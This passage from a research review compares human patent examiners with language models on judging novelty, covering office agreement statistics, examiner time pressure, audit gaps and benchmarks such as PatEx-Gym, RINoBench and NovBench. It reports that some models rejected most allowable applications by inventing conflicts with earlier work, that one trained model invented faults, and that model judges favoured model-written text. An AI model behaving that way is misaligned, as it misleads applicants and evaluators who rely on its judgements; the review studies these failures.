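Differing standards also lower kappa. In the right-hand column of the table, the strict office refuses everything the lenient one refuses, and more. Even if the two offices ranked every invention in the same order and made no errors, kappa would be only 0.18, because one applies a stricter standard. A low kappa means that one office's verdict is a poor guide to another's, but the cause could be error or differing standards.

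None of this measures disagreement about novelty alone. Examiners can also refuse an application because the invention is obvious, because the law doesn't allow patents on that kind of thing, or because the description is unclear. We shouldn't expect the same kappa for the narrower question of whether one earlier document discloses the whole claim, because there examiners have a particular text to argue about.

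Two examiners who both grant a patent can also have disagreed about what to allow. Applicants usually change their claims after an objection, so one examiner may have allowed the plant pot as filed while another allowed it only after the copper strip was added to the claim. Both applications then count as granted. About a quarter of the applications came through the PCT, where offices share a search report, so their decisions are probably more alike than if each office had examined the application independently.

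Applicants also choose where to file, and someone with a weak invention might avoid Japan. De Rassenfosse and colleagues checked for this kind of selection by comparing the average merit of the inventions at each office. The averages were close, from 3.58 in South Korea to 3.84 in China, so they concluded that selection wasn't a concern. The check is weaker than it looks, because the merit estimates come from the same decisions that selection would have affected.

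### Examiners in the same office

Examiners in one office are supposed to apply the same standard, so differences between them are harder to defend as policy. In *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, Lemley and Sampat (2012) followed nearly 10,000 applications that reached the US office in January 2001 and went to 2,797 examiners. Experienced examiners cited less prior art than new ones, granted more patents, and more often granted them without raising any objection. Lemley and Sampat also cite an earlier study of American examiners by Cockburn, Kortum and Stern, which concluded that "there may be as many patent offices as there are patent examiners."

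Experienced American examiners may cite fewer documents because they know which ones matter, or because they get less time per application, and Lemley and Sampat couldn't separate the two effects. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, separated them by following individual examiners through their careers, using over a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts the time allowed per application by roughly 10% to 15%. Other promotions and pay rises leave it unchanged, and promotions don't arrive after a fixed number of years, so they could distinguish the effect of time from that of seniority.

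Frakes and Wasserman found that when patent examiners had less time, they searched less, raised fewer obviousness objections and granted more patents. Senior examiners (grade GS-14) get about half as much time per application as junior ones (GS-7), and grant rates rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points between those grades. Some of the results suggest that experience itself made examiners slightly stricter, after accounting for promotions.

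Frakes and Wasserman checked what happened to the same inventions abroad, to test whether the extra patents were good ones that slower examiners had wrongly refused. American patents granted after the promotions that cut examination time were less likely to have successful counterparts at the European and Japanese offices, which spend more on each application. This suggests that the extra patents were weaker than average, assuming the stricter offices were right.

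Time pressure pushes American examiners towards wrongly granting patents rather than wrongly refusing them. The burden of proof is on the patent office, and finding reasons to refuse takes time, especially for obviousness. An examiner who runs out of time therefore, in effect, defaults to treating the invention as patentable.

Examiners are still short of time. GAO estimates that they get an average of about 20 hours per application, and searching can take about half of that. A junior examiner may get 30.2 hours for a fishing lure application, more than twice what the most senior examiners get for the same one. In most of the six focus groups GAO held with nearly 50 randomly chosen examiners, participants said they often didn't complete a thorough search. In some groups, they said more time would probably have let them find closer documents.

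### What quality audits find

The US patent office's own quality figures look much better than a kappa of 0.18. The USPTO reported 96.2% compliance with the novelty requirement in fiscal 2025, against a target of 94%. Its reviewers check about 12,000 decisions a year, around 1% of the total. GAO found that in fiscal 2023, compliance with each of the four main legal requirements was between 92% and 98%, but only 84% of patents met all four.

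These reviewers see an examiner's finished decision, which probably makes them more likely to agree with it than if they had started from the application alone. They also differ in how often they find fault. *The United States Patent and Trademark Office Needs to Strengthen Its Patent...* (U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, 2025) describes one reviewer who found fault on obviousness with 3 of 231 decisions, when the average rate of about 11% would have meant roughly 25. Reviewers specialise by technology, so this one may have had an easier field, but 8 of the 62 reviewers had significantly lower rates than their colleagues in at least two years out of three.

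Nobody checked whether those eight were too lenient. The office was supposed to audit reviewers who found a number of faults more than three standard deviations from the average in either direction, but the lower cutoff was negative, so no reviewer could be audited for finding too few. About 82% of reviews overall found nothing wrong, and the office had no written rule that a supervisor should check any of these. Findings of an error, by contrast, went through several further checks.

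GAO found the same imbalance in reviews that managers had reopened. Of the 41 outcomes managers changed, 39 went from "noncompliant" to "compliant". Supervisors' separate reviews of individual examiners are even less strict. An examiner's error rate is the number of faulty decisions the supervisor finds divided by all the decisions the examiner made that year, including those nobody reviewed. An examiner who made 140 decisions, of which 8 were reviewed and all 8 were faulty, has an error rate of 5.7% and passes. The official figures can therefore miss many errors, and they are more likely to miss a wrongly granted patent that a reviewer approved than a reviewer's mistaken complaint.

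Challenges by competitors are a tougher test, because a company facing a patent claim may pay for a much longer search. About a third of the patents in trials that ended at the US office's appeal board in fiscal 2023 lost some or all of their claims. An internal study described by GAO found that in most such cases the original examiner had not seen the earlier documents that the challenger produced. So examiners had usually missed the document rather than misjudged it. The one-third figure doesn't apply to patents in general, because competitors challenge fewer than 1% of patents at the board and presumably pick those that look weakest.

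### A human benchmark for search and verdicts

For search, the collaborative pilot gives a rough benchmark of 75% recall, measured against a list that several examiners had improved. A second examiner who had not seen the first report might well reproduce less than 75% of a colleague's citations, because there are often several documents to choose from. It would therefore be unfair to fault a model for not matching one examiner's list exactly. Human colleagues added new documents to 70% of the reports in the pilot, so when a model cites something the examiner did not, a specialist should read the document before anyone counts it as a false alarm.

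In Lemley and Sampat's sample, examiners cited an average of 5.75 earlier patents per granted patent but only 0.16 other publications. Examiners probably cite other publications more often now. In 2024, 27.8% of European search reports cited at least one, according to the EPO's *Search* statistics. Even so, matching examiners on patents doesn't show that a model can find an earlier idea in a journal or conference paper.

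The 72.3% agreement between patent offices is a poor target for verdicts, because a program that granted every application would have matched the decisions on those two-office inventions 81.6% of the time. Search reports are skewed the other way. In 2024, 83.7% of European reports cited at least one document that counted against the novelty or inventive step of at least one claim, so a program that always predicted such a document would be right about five times in six. Testers need to report misses and false alarms separately, and to say which office's standard they used.

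The best comparison would come from having two examiners in the same office handle the same application without seeing each other's work. In 2021 the Commerce Department's Inspector General recommended that the US patent office do this with randomly chosen applications. The results would show how often two examiners applying the same standard find the same documents, and how often they reach the same verdict on novelty.

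## Language models given the patent examiner's task

PatEx-Gym, a test environment that Wang and colleagues released in October 2026, has a language-model agent examine 1,000 US patent applications without seeing what the real examiner did. For each application, the agent gets the claims as the inventors first filed them. It searches for earlier work, opens the documents that look promising and writes an office action, the letter in which an examiner allows or rejects the claims and gives reasons. Wang and colleagues then compare the agent's letter with the first one the real examiner sent.

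The examiners' letters cite 2,946 patents and 178 scientific papers, about three documents per application. The agents search 1,011,901 patents and 52,105 papers with three tools. The first finds documents that contain a given combination of words, the second (BM25) ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and the third (BGE-M3) ranks them by how close their meaning is to the query's. An agent must finish within 50 steps.

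The task is easier than an examiner's in one way. There is always something to find, because Wang and colleagues checked that the collection contains every cited document.

### Documents found, opened and used

For each application, Wang and colleagues follow the examiner's citations through the agent's work and calculate recall at three points:

- search recall = cited documents that the agent's searches returned / all cited documents
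- visit recall = cited documents that the agent opened / all cited documents
- select recall = cited documents that the agent relied on in its letter / all cited documents

Suppose the examiner rejected the self-watering plant pot by combining the 1987 pot patent with the 2009 article about rain barrels. An agent's searches return both, but it opens and uses only the patent. Its search recall is 100%, and its visit and select recall are both 50%. The searches found everything the agent needed to object to the copper strip, but its letter doesn't mention the rain barrels.

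The table gives averages over all the applications for seven of the thirteen models. Decision accuracy is the share of applications on which the agent and the examiner reached the same decision.

| Model | Found | Opened | Used | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.7% | 35.6% | 32.4% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.1% | 26.8% | 24.7% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 41.4% | 30.1% | 29.1% | 85.6% |
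| PatEx-Agent | 38.7% | 23.2% | 18.2% | 82.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 37.8% | 24.7% | 19.3% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 35.5% | 21.8% | 19.5% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23.2% | 12.1% | 12.0% | 69.7% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest recall at all three points. Even so, out of every 100 cited documents, it failed to find about 51, found but did not open 13, and opened but did not use 3. About three-quarters of the losses therefore occurred in the search, and most of the rest occurred when the agent saw a title and abstract and chose not to read further.

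The agents rarely set aside a cited document once they had opened it. This doesn't prove that they compare documents well, because select recall counts the right patent when an agent relies on it, even if the agent misreads it.

Papers were easier to find than patents, perhaps because the collection of papers is a twentieth the size. PatEx-Agent, a small model that Wang and colleagues trained for this task, found 69.4% of the cited papers but opened only 37.6% and used 27.7%.

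Wang and colleagues describe two AI patent applications that show how an agent can lose a document it has found. In the successful case, the agent split the claim into concepts, reworded its queries for the different tools, opened the likely candidates and decided what each one was supposed to prove. It reached the same decision as the examiner, on the same legal ground.

In the other case, the search also returned the document the examiner had relied on, but the agent never opened it. The letter gave no incorrect grounds for rejection, but it left out part of the examiner's case. A reader of the letter would have needed the search log to learn that the search had found the missing document.

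Making agents open more of the documents they find would be a fairly simple improvement. For Claude Opus 5, it could recover at most the 13 documents in 100 that the model found but ignored, and it would not recover the 51 in 100 that the model never found.

### Agents against plain search engines

Wang and colleagues also tested twelve retrievers, which are search engines that rank documents without reasoning. They counted how many of the cited patents appeared among the first 10, 20, 50 or 100 results. To compare the agents on equal terms, they took the patents from each agent's searches in order and stopped at the same cutoffs.

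| System | First 10 | First 20 | First 50 | First 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 12.8% | 15.2% | 19.7% | 23.9% |
| BGE-M3 alone | 16.0% | 19.7% | 26.1% | 31.9% |
| PatEmbed-Large alone | 22.7% | 28.6% | 38.2% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 as agent | 19.3% | 28.0% | 37.4% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B as agent | 14.9% | 19.2% | 23.6% | 24.1% |

PatEmbed-Large, a retriever specialised in patents, produces a single ranked list. It did slightly better at finding patents than Claude Opus 5, the best agent, at every length, but it can't read the documents or give a verdict.

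However, the agents didn't have PatEmbed-Large. With BM25, BGE-M3 and the word-combination search, Claude Opus 5 found 45.7% of the cited patents in its first 100 results, compared with 31.9% for BGE-M3 alone. So choosing good queries helped about as much as switching to a better engine would have. Qwen3.5-4B had the same tools but found less than BGE-M3 did alone.

With the better engine, Qwen3.5-4B's search recall rose from 23.2% to 24.6%, but its select recall fell from 12.0% to 11.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the better engine returned more documents that looked alike, which made it harder to pick the right ones.

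Training the same small model helped much more. PatEx-Agent, which is Qwen3.5-4B trained on about 3,000 searches run by a larger model, GLM-5.3, has a search recall of 38.7%. Wang and colleagues chose those searches from 10,000 by automatically scoring their quality, without using examiners' citations. When they trained on 3,000 randomly chosen searches instead, select recall stayed at 12.0%.

### What a program that always rejects would score

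A decision accuracy of 87% may not show much skill, because US examiners reject most applications in their first letter. A program that rejected every application without reading it would score exactly the share of rejections in the test, which Wang and colleagues show only in a chart, without giving the number.

*PatRe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier test by some of the same researchers, gives a rough idea of how often examiners first reject an application. It collected the full correspondence on 480 recent US patents, including 435 non-final rejections, the usual form of a first refusal. Some patents probably received more than one, so at most 91% of them can have started with a non-final rejection. But all of these applications eventually succeeded, and examiners presumably first reject a larger share of the ones that fail. For PatEx-Gym, a share between 80% and 90% seems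 a reasonable guess.

| Share of rejections in the test | Score for always rejecting | Models that would score lower |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 3 of 13 |
| 85% | 85% | 8 of 13 |
| 88% | 88% | 13 of 13 |

So the best decision accuracy in PatEx-Gym may be no better than that of a program that rejects every application without reading it. The agents may not reject everything, but decision accuracy can't show whether they can tell new inventions from old ones. To show that, testers would have to report how many of the allowed applications an agent rejected, which for the always-reject program is all of them.

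Qwen3.6-27B had the highest decision accuracy, 87.6%, but used only 19.5% of the cited documents. Claude Opus 5 scored 87.0% and used 32.4%. The difference in accuracy is six applications out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. An applicant who received Qwen3.6-27B's letter would usually get the right decision, but the letter would leave out most of the documents that support it.

The agents' legal grounds also often differed from the examiner's. Wang and colleagues score the overlap between the two sets of grounds from 0 to 100. If the examiner objects that a claim is obvious and unclear, and the agent objects that it is obvious and not new, the score is 50. Claude Opus 5 again had the best average, 56.9.

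Three language models also rated the letters from 0 to 10. They gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 7.34 and Qwen3.6-27B an average of 5.96, so they distinguished between agents that were level on decision accuracy. The three raters largely agreed on the ranking, but one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was also being rated and comes from the same company as the top-rated agent.

### Documents that the examiner did not cite

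All three recall figures are calculated as if the examiner's citations were the complete list of right answers, although the patent offices' collaborative pilot showed that examiners miss documents. An agent gets no credit for finding an uncited document, even one that is just as good as a cited one.

Accounting for this objection could raise the models' results a great deal. If Claude Opus 5 had found an equally good substitute for half of the cited documents it didn't use, it would have matched or adequately replaced 66% of the examiner's citations instead of 32%, though nobody knows whether half is realistic.

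The averages also don't show how often an agent ends up with nothing useful. With three cited documents per application, a select recall of about a third could mean that the agent used one of the three nearly every time, so almost every inventor would receive at least one relevant document. It could also mean that the agent used all three in a third of the applications and none in the rest, so two inventors in three would receive none of the examiner's documents.

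The objection is weaker for comparisons between models, because the same incomplete list applies to all of them. Qwen3.5-4B could match Claude Opus 5 only if it were unusually good at finding substitutes, which seems unlikely. The objection also doesn't fully excuse agents for not opening documents they found. An agent may already have had something better, but an abstract isn't enough to confirm that.

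Examiners' lists of citations may become less complete. According to GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, an audit published in November 2026, the office's efforts to reduce its backlog put the quality of examination at risk. If examiners search less, agents scored against their citations will lose credit for more good documents.

Re-grading a sample by hand would settle most of this. The testers could take, say, 200 random applications, pool the documents that the examiner and the agent relied on, and hide who chose each one. Two specialists would then independently compare every document with the claim, element by element. The most useful result would be how often each side's documents, alone or in combination, were enough to defeat the claim. With 200 applications, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points.

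The specialists would learn most from applications where the agent used none of the examiner's documents. They would also catch false alarms, but they still couldn't count documents that both the examiner and the agent had missed.

Based on the current figures, I think that Claude Opus 5's true performance is above 32% and that nobody has yet shown it to be close to an examiner's.

### Tests of single steps

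Other researchers have tested parts of the examiner's work separately. In *Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?*, Ikoma and Mitamura (2025) left out the search and gave models a claim from a computing patent and the paragraphs that the examiner had cited against it. Half of the claims were originals that the examiner had rejected as not new, and half were amended versions that the examiner later accepted, so guessing would score 50%.

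OpenAI's GPT-4o scored between 54% and 58%, depending on the prompt. Meta's Llama 3 70B had the best result, 62.4%, identifying 33% of the old claims and wrongly flagging 8% of the new ones as old. One of the researchers tried 20 examples and got 12 right, so the task may be hard for anyone who sees only the cited paragraphs, without the drawings or the rest of the document.

GPT-4o did much better, scoring 72.9%, when it saw the claim without the earlier document. Applicants amend a claim by adding detail, so the accepted versions averaged 216 words and the rejected ones 112. Ikoma and Mitamura balanced claim lengths in the training data but not in the main test set. A model could therefore score well on that test set by using a claim's level of detail, without comparing the claim with the earlier document.

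Ikoma and Mitamura also read 20 of Llama 3 70B's answers closely. All six wrong verdicts were misses. In one, the claim described a memory system that creates and stores parity, extra data for detecting errors. The model missed this in the cited text, which implied it without using the word. In another application, the model reached the right verdict but overlooked that a "speculative instruction prefix" in the earlier document was an example of the broader kind of instruction in the claim. These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current ones perform, but implied disclosures and specific examples of a general claim are still good cases to test.

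FiNE-Patents, a 2026 dataset by Knappich, Hätty and colleagues, has models use passages retrieved from earlier patents to predict novelty in finer detail, because a single verdict doesn't show which element of a claim a model got wrong.

*PANORAMA* (Lim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) splits patent examination into stages, using 8,143 US records that include the applications, cited documents, rejections and allowances. One task is to identify which earlier documents conflict with a claim. Another is to decide on the reason for rejection, in particular whether the claim lacks novelty or is obvious. An overall decision to reject does not distinguish between these two reasons.

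PatRe had ten models write whole office actions with no documents, with the documents cited in the real case, and with a mixture of cited documents and irrelevant search results. GPT-5-mini matched the examiner's decision 51.4%, 50.0% and 52.7% of the time in these three settings, so having the right documents made almost no difference to its accuracy. The real office actions were of four kinds, and 44.6% were allowances. Without documents, half of the models scored below a program that always allowed the patent.

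Several models in PatRe rejected far too many applications. DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B rejected more than nine in ten of the applications that examiners had allowed, often by inventing conflicts with earlier work. Ikoma and Mitamura found the opposite bias, towards "novel". The difference may come from the prompts. A model told to check whether every element is present in earlier work can answer "novel" if just one seems to be missing, while a model told to write an office action may imitate the typical office action, which raises objections.

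The models also had more trouble spotting lack of novelty than obviousness, missing 40.3% of the novelty objections that examiners had raised but only 7.6% of the obviousness objections. Obviousness is the most common objection in these records, so a model that raises it nearly every time will rarely miss it.

When GPT-5-mini was given the right documents, its letters scored 7.8 out of 10 for clarity but 3.1 for soundness. Another language model assigned the scores, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of three human experts. GPT-5-mini scored 9.2 overall when it wrote the applicant's reply to a rejection, compared with 4.9 when it wrote the rejection. A model may therefore give a much more convincing answer when asked to defend an idea's novelty than when asked to find the problem with it.

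### AI search tools in the US patent office

The US patent office already uses AI widely. In September 2026, its chief information officer, Deborah Stephens, said that Scout, the office's own language model tool, had over 7,000 users and that another tool had summarised more than 100,000 applications for examiners (Will, 2026, *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says*). The office is also considering tools that would draft office actions. A month later, the acting commissioner for patents, Barry Schindler, said that giving examiners AI agents could shorten the review process to one year (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). None of these statements addresses whether the tools find the right documents.

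The office's Automated Search Pilot came closer to testing that. The USPTO launched it in October 2025, saying it would test how well the office's internal AI tool searches for prior art before an examiner starts work. According to the USPTO's *automated search pilot program* page, the tool uses an application's text and classification to look for similar documents in US and foreign patent collections. It sends the applicant up to ten documents, ranked by relevance. The applicant doesn't have to respond, but can amend the claims early or abandon the application and recover some of the fees.

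Few applicants took part in the pilot. The office first planned for at least 1,600 applications and later doubled the target to 3,200. In April 2026 the USPTO (2026) extended the pilot, which has since closed, to 1 June to gather more information. Around that time, the law firm Osha Attorneys reported from the office's dashboard that the office had received 169 petitions and granted 76, even though it had waived the $450 fee in March.

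The published evaluation plan covers how the lists affect applicants' decisions, whether the office could produce them on a larger scale, and how useful applicants find them, but not how the ten documents compare with those that examiners later cite. Outsiders could make this comparison, because the office puts each list in the application's file, which becomes public once the application is published. In PatEx-Gym, the best retriever's first ten results contained only 22.7% of the cited patents, so a short list from a different tool could also leave out most of what an examiner would cite.

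Such a comparison would probably overstate the tool's performance. The office trained it partly on citations between patent documents, so it may have learned examiners' habits, including what they tend to overlook. Examiners also consider the list of ten documents during their own search, and may cite one they would not have found themselves. A fairer test would withhold the list until the examiner had finished searching.

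## Language models rating the novelty of research ideas against expert reviewers

Academic reviewers also judge novelty, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews. In 2022 and 2023 ICLR asked reviewers for numerical novelty scores, which gave researchers thousands of human judgments to compare with those of language models.

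### How reviews became a test

In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Tim Schopf and Michael Färber turned these reviews into a test called RINoBench. They started with 6,410 submissions, each scored by about three reviewers for "technical novelty and significance" and "empirical novelty and significance". They dropped every paper on which any of these scores differed by more than one point, which left 3,535. They then averaged all the scores for each remaining paper and sorted the averages into five classes, from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel).

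A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, then condensed each paper into a short idea with a problem, an objective and an approach, and merged the reviewers' comments into a single justification for the score. Schopf and Färber paired each idea with the titles and abstracts of works that its paper cited in the introduction and related-work section, about 25 on average. They kept an idea only if the model found support for every argument in the justification, either in the idea or in those abstracts. This left 1,381 ideas.

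The last filter removes some of the most useful cases. If a reviewer objected that an uncited earlier paper already contained the idea, the abstracts would probably not support the objection, and the filter would remove the idea. RINoBench therefore tests how well a model compares an idea with the papers its authors cited.

### Seven models against fixed answers

Schopf and Färber tested seven models on 277 of the ideas. They gave each model the scoring rubric, an idea and its related works, and asked for a score with a short explanation.

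Two measures compare the model's scores with the reviewers'. The first is mean error, the average distance between the two scores. The second is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five classes. A class's F1 is high only if the model finds most of the ideas in that class and is usually right when it assigns an idea to it. Because macro-F1 weights the classes equally, the 15 ideas in class 1 count as much as the 87 in class 3. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the class sizes alone (15, 60, 87, 81 and 34), without a model.

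| | Macro-F1 (higher is better) | Mean error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.2 | 0.93 |
| o3 | 16.2 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.6 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.6 | 1.00 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.0 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.5 | 1.04 |
| Guessing at random | 18.5 | 1.44 |
| Always answering 3 | 9.6 | 0.86 |
| Always answering 4 | 9.1 | 1.03 |

Random guessing had a higher macro-F1 than every model, and always answering 3 had a smaller mean error. Llama 3.3 70B did about as well as always answering 4. Most of the models' answers were 3 or 4, and no model identified any of the 15 ideas in class 1.

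With only 15 such ideas, a model that could recognise one in six would still miss all of them about 6% of the time. But all seven models missed all 15, which suggests a shared bias against rating ideas as not new. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

The scores may also contain more information than the table shows. A model that rated every idea one point too high would do badly on both measures even though it ranked the ideas correctly. Schopf and Färber don't report how well the models ranked the ideas, but *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) does for a different set of ideas. GPT-5.2's scores had a rank correlation of 0.46 with experts' scores, compared with 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. The better models can therefore partly predict which ideas experts will rate as more novel, and users can correct for some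 of the pull towards middle scores.

### Similar reasons, different scores

The models' explanations were much better than their scores. GPT-4.1 compared GPT-5's explanations with the reviewers' and found that GPT-5 mentioned about 90% of the old elements they had pointed out and 86% of the new ones. Fewer than 1% of GPT-5's points lacked support in the material it was given.

Reviewers often give only one or two arguments, and GPT-5 listed so many that it was likely to include theirs. A language model also merged the reviewers' comments, so some of the resemblance may come from two models summarising in similar ways.

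Scoring an idea also requires judging how much each point matters. Suppose a reviewer and a model both identify the self-watering plant pot's reservoir, wick and float as old and only its copper strip as new. The reviewer considers the strip trivial and gives the pot a 2, while the model gives it a 4. They agree on what earlier work discloses but not on whether the strip is enough of an advance.

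The rubric is ambiguous in such cases because many ideas fit both class 2, "a minor variation of existing work", and class 3, which includes "incremental updates". Someone using a model to check an idea would probably learn more from the model's list of the idea's old elements than from the score.

### Published questions against generated ones

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, studied research questions, which are simpler to compare than full ideas. Their test, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions that language models reconstructed from 746 recent computer science papers. Other models read the earlier work behind each question and wrote five new questions. Two model judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then scored these questions and the one reconstructed from the paper.

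For 50 of the published questions, two human experts also compared each question with the best of five from GPT-5.5 and had to choose the less obvious one, without knowing which was which.

| | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the published question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

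With 50 questions, each percentage has a margin of error of up to 14 points. The preferences of the first expert and both models are too lopsided to be chance, but the second expert's 28 to 19 split could easily be chance.

The comparison also included five questions from GPT-5.5 and only one other. If a judge ranked the six at random, one of GPT-5.5's would come first 83% of the time. Gemini preferred a generated question 82% of the time, so its preference rate alone doesn't show a bias towards text written by models. Its disagreement with the first expert is stronger evidence of bias, because that expert usually rejected even the best of the five.

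The experts complained that many generated questions were narrow and stayed too close to one background paper. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the model judges which question was less tied to a single source, Gemini chose the published one 41 times out of 50 and DeepSeek 45 times. The models could detect the narrowness when asked, but didn't count it against a question's novelty.

They may have been partly right, since a narrow question may never have been asked before. The experts were judging obviousness, which is closer to inventive step than to anticipation, and nobody in this comparison searched for an earlier paper that asked the same question.

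Sinhahajari and colleagues then instructed Gemini 3.1 Pro to write broader questions and tested another 50. The experts still preferred the published questions, by 31 to 12 and 28 to 18. Gemini chose its own questions by 25 to 11, but DeepSeek was almost evenly split, 20 to 19. How much models and experts disagree therefore depends on which model judges and how the questions were written.

### Judging the authors' own claims

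A model can also assess novelty in written comments, as reviewers do. *NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,684 papers from a 2023 conference on language processing, along with the reviewers' comments on their novelty. Each model saw an average of about five sentences from a paper's introduction explaining what was new, and then had to write positive, neutral and negative comments on the paper's novelty.

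Wu and colleagues checked how many of the reviewers' points had a close match in each model's comments. GPT-4o matched about 23%, and the best model trained on peer reviews matched 27%. A point could count as unmatched because the model missed it or worded it quite differently.

Wu and colleagues also measured how closely the comments followed the authors' description. GPT-4o scored 3.7 out of 5 and the human reviewers 2.8. Wu and colleagues explain that reviewers score lower because they draw on their knowledge of the field instead of repeating the introduction. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model judges novelty well, since a model that restates a false claim to be first can score well and still be wrong.

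GPT-4o also wrote fewer negative comments than the reviewers. SEA-S, one of the models trained on peer reviews, wrote more negative comments and sometimes exaggerated or invented faults. Training on reviews can apparently make a model sound critical without teaching it to recognize what is new.

If models rely on authors' claims, papers that claim to be new should get higher scores. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) looked for this pattern in 99,245 journal articles that British universities had submitted to the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national research assessment. Kousha and Thelwall compiled 282 three-word phrases that signal novelty, such as "a novel approach", and found at least one in 17.5% of the abstracts. ChatGPT rated each article from one to four stars based only on its title and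 abstract.

Abstracts with a novelty phrase scored 0.08 to 0.11 stars higher in all four broad subject areas. The difference came mostly from originality scores. In health and life sciences, these abstracts scored 0.116 higher for originality but only 0.002 higher for rigour.

This doesn't prove that the phrases raised the scores. Researchers who are the first to do something are more likely to say so, and a good judge would give their work higher scores for originality with or without the phrase. Longer abstracts have more room for such phrases and may also score higher for other reasons.

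Comparing ChatGPT's scores with expert scores for the same articles could show whether ChatGPT rewarded the phrases more than experts did. But the REF deleted the individual scores, so Kousha and Thelwall had to use each department's average. If an ordinary department published one outstanding article that claimed to be a first, ChatGPT would seem to overrate it even if it scored the article correctly.

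Kousha and Thelwall describe an experiment by M. Li and colleagues that tested whether the phrases matter by changing the wording of papers but not the research. Language models rewrote 120 ICLR submissions to make the novelty claims sound bolder or more cautious. AI reviewers generally gave the bolder versions higher scores and the cautious ones lower scores, though the effects varied between models. So wording can change scores, at least for machine-learning papers, but nobody knows how much of the 0.1-star difference it explains.

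### Publication dates as an answer key

Some researchers have used publication dates instead of reviewers' opinions to measure novelty. *Evaluating and Enhancing Large Language Models for Novelty Assessment in Scholarly Publications* (Lin, Peng and Fang, 2024) introduced an early test of this kind, SchNovel, which contains 15,000 pairs of papers from six fields. The papers in each pair were published two to ten years apart, and the test treats the later one as more novel.

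The assumption that later papers are more novel is often wrong. Under it, Mary Tai's 1994 paper on the trapezoidal rule would count as more novel than any paper on glucose curves from the 1980s, including one with a new method. A model can also do well by recognising which paper sounds more recent. In one set of computer science pairs, GPT-4o-mini chose the later paper 55% of the time when the gap was two years and 79% when it was ten, as expected if it were partly guessing dates.

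Lin and colleagues got their best results with RAG-Novelty, a method that retrieves similar papers before the model answers. It was right on 72% of the computer science pairs, compared with 64% for a plain prompt. But its instructions included the hint that a later average date among the retrieved papers generally meant a more novel paper, which gives away part of the answer. Some of the smaller models chose mostly by the order of the two papers. Mistral 7B picked the second one almost every time, so it scored 50%.

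In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) checked whether researchers later published work resembling a model's ideas. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 200 ideas, half of them after retrieving papers from before June 2023. Jiang compared the ideas with 27,589 papers from the following two and a half years. An idea scored high if it closely resembled a later paper that had many citations or appeared at a top conference, and zero if it resembled none.

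Another model, Qwen3-32B, rated the ideas for novelty. Among the 100 generated with retrieval, those it rated more novel tended to have lower HindSight scores, with a correlation of −0.29. For the other 100, the correlation was −0.14, which could be due to chance. Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel.

The result is also consistent with the judge being good at rating novelty, because an unusual idea is less likely than an obvious next step to resemble what other people soon publish. Jiang acknowledges that the score may undervalue revolutionary ideas. The score also doesn't account for whether an idea was already old in June 2023, so a familiar idea on a popular topic could score very well.

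The dates are also a problem, because Llama's training data run to December 2023, six months into the period it was supposed to predict. Jiang presents this gap as a safety margin, but it means the model may have seen some of the later papers. HindSight is better evidence of whether ideas resemble successful research than of whether they are new.

### How far reviewers agree

A model can't agree with every reviewer if the reviewers disagree with one another. Schopf and Färber's first filter removed 45% of the ICLR papers because reviewers' novelty scores differed by more than one point. The two experts in RQ-Bench agreed on 60% of the first 50 comparisons. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.21, a modest level. For each pairing of an expert with a model judge, kappa is between 0.03 and 0.06, barely better than chance.

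Low agreement is normal in peer review. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of 48 studies of manuscript review in which the average kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.17. Kappa values for patent offices are close to this.

In *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025) looked at why reviewers disagree about novelty. On one paper, reviewers applied different standards. Half considered the method and the others the application, and they reached opposite conclusions. On a paper about protein design, reviewers who knew the field's history recognised a technique as old, while others thought it was new because they hadn't come across the earlier work.

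The best evidence on acceptance comes from NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, which had two separate committees review the same papers in 2021. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had repeated the process. Huang (2026) writes in *The Review Lottery* that the experiment covered 882 papers, of which one committee accepted 206 and the other 195.

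### What a perfect judge could score

These figures give a rough idea of how well a perfect judge could do. Suppose each committee makes the wrong decision with probability e, independently of the other and equally often for good and bad papers. The committees disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

2e(1 − e) = 0.23, so e ≈ 0.13.

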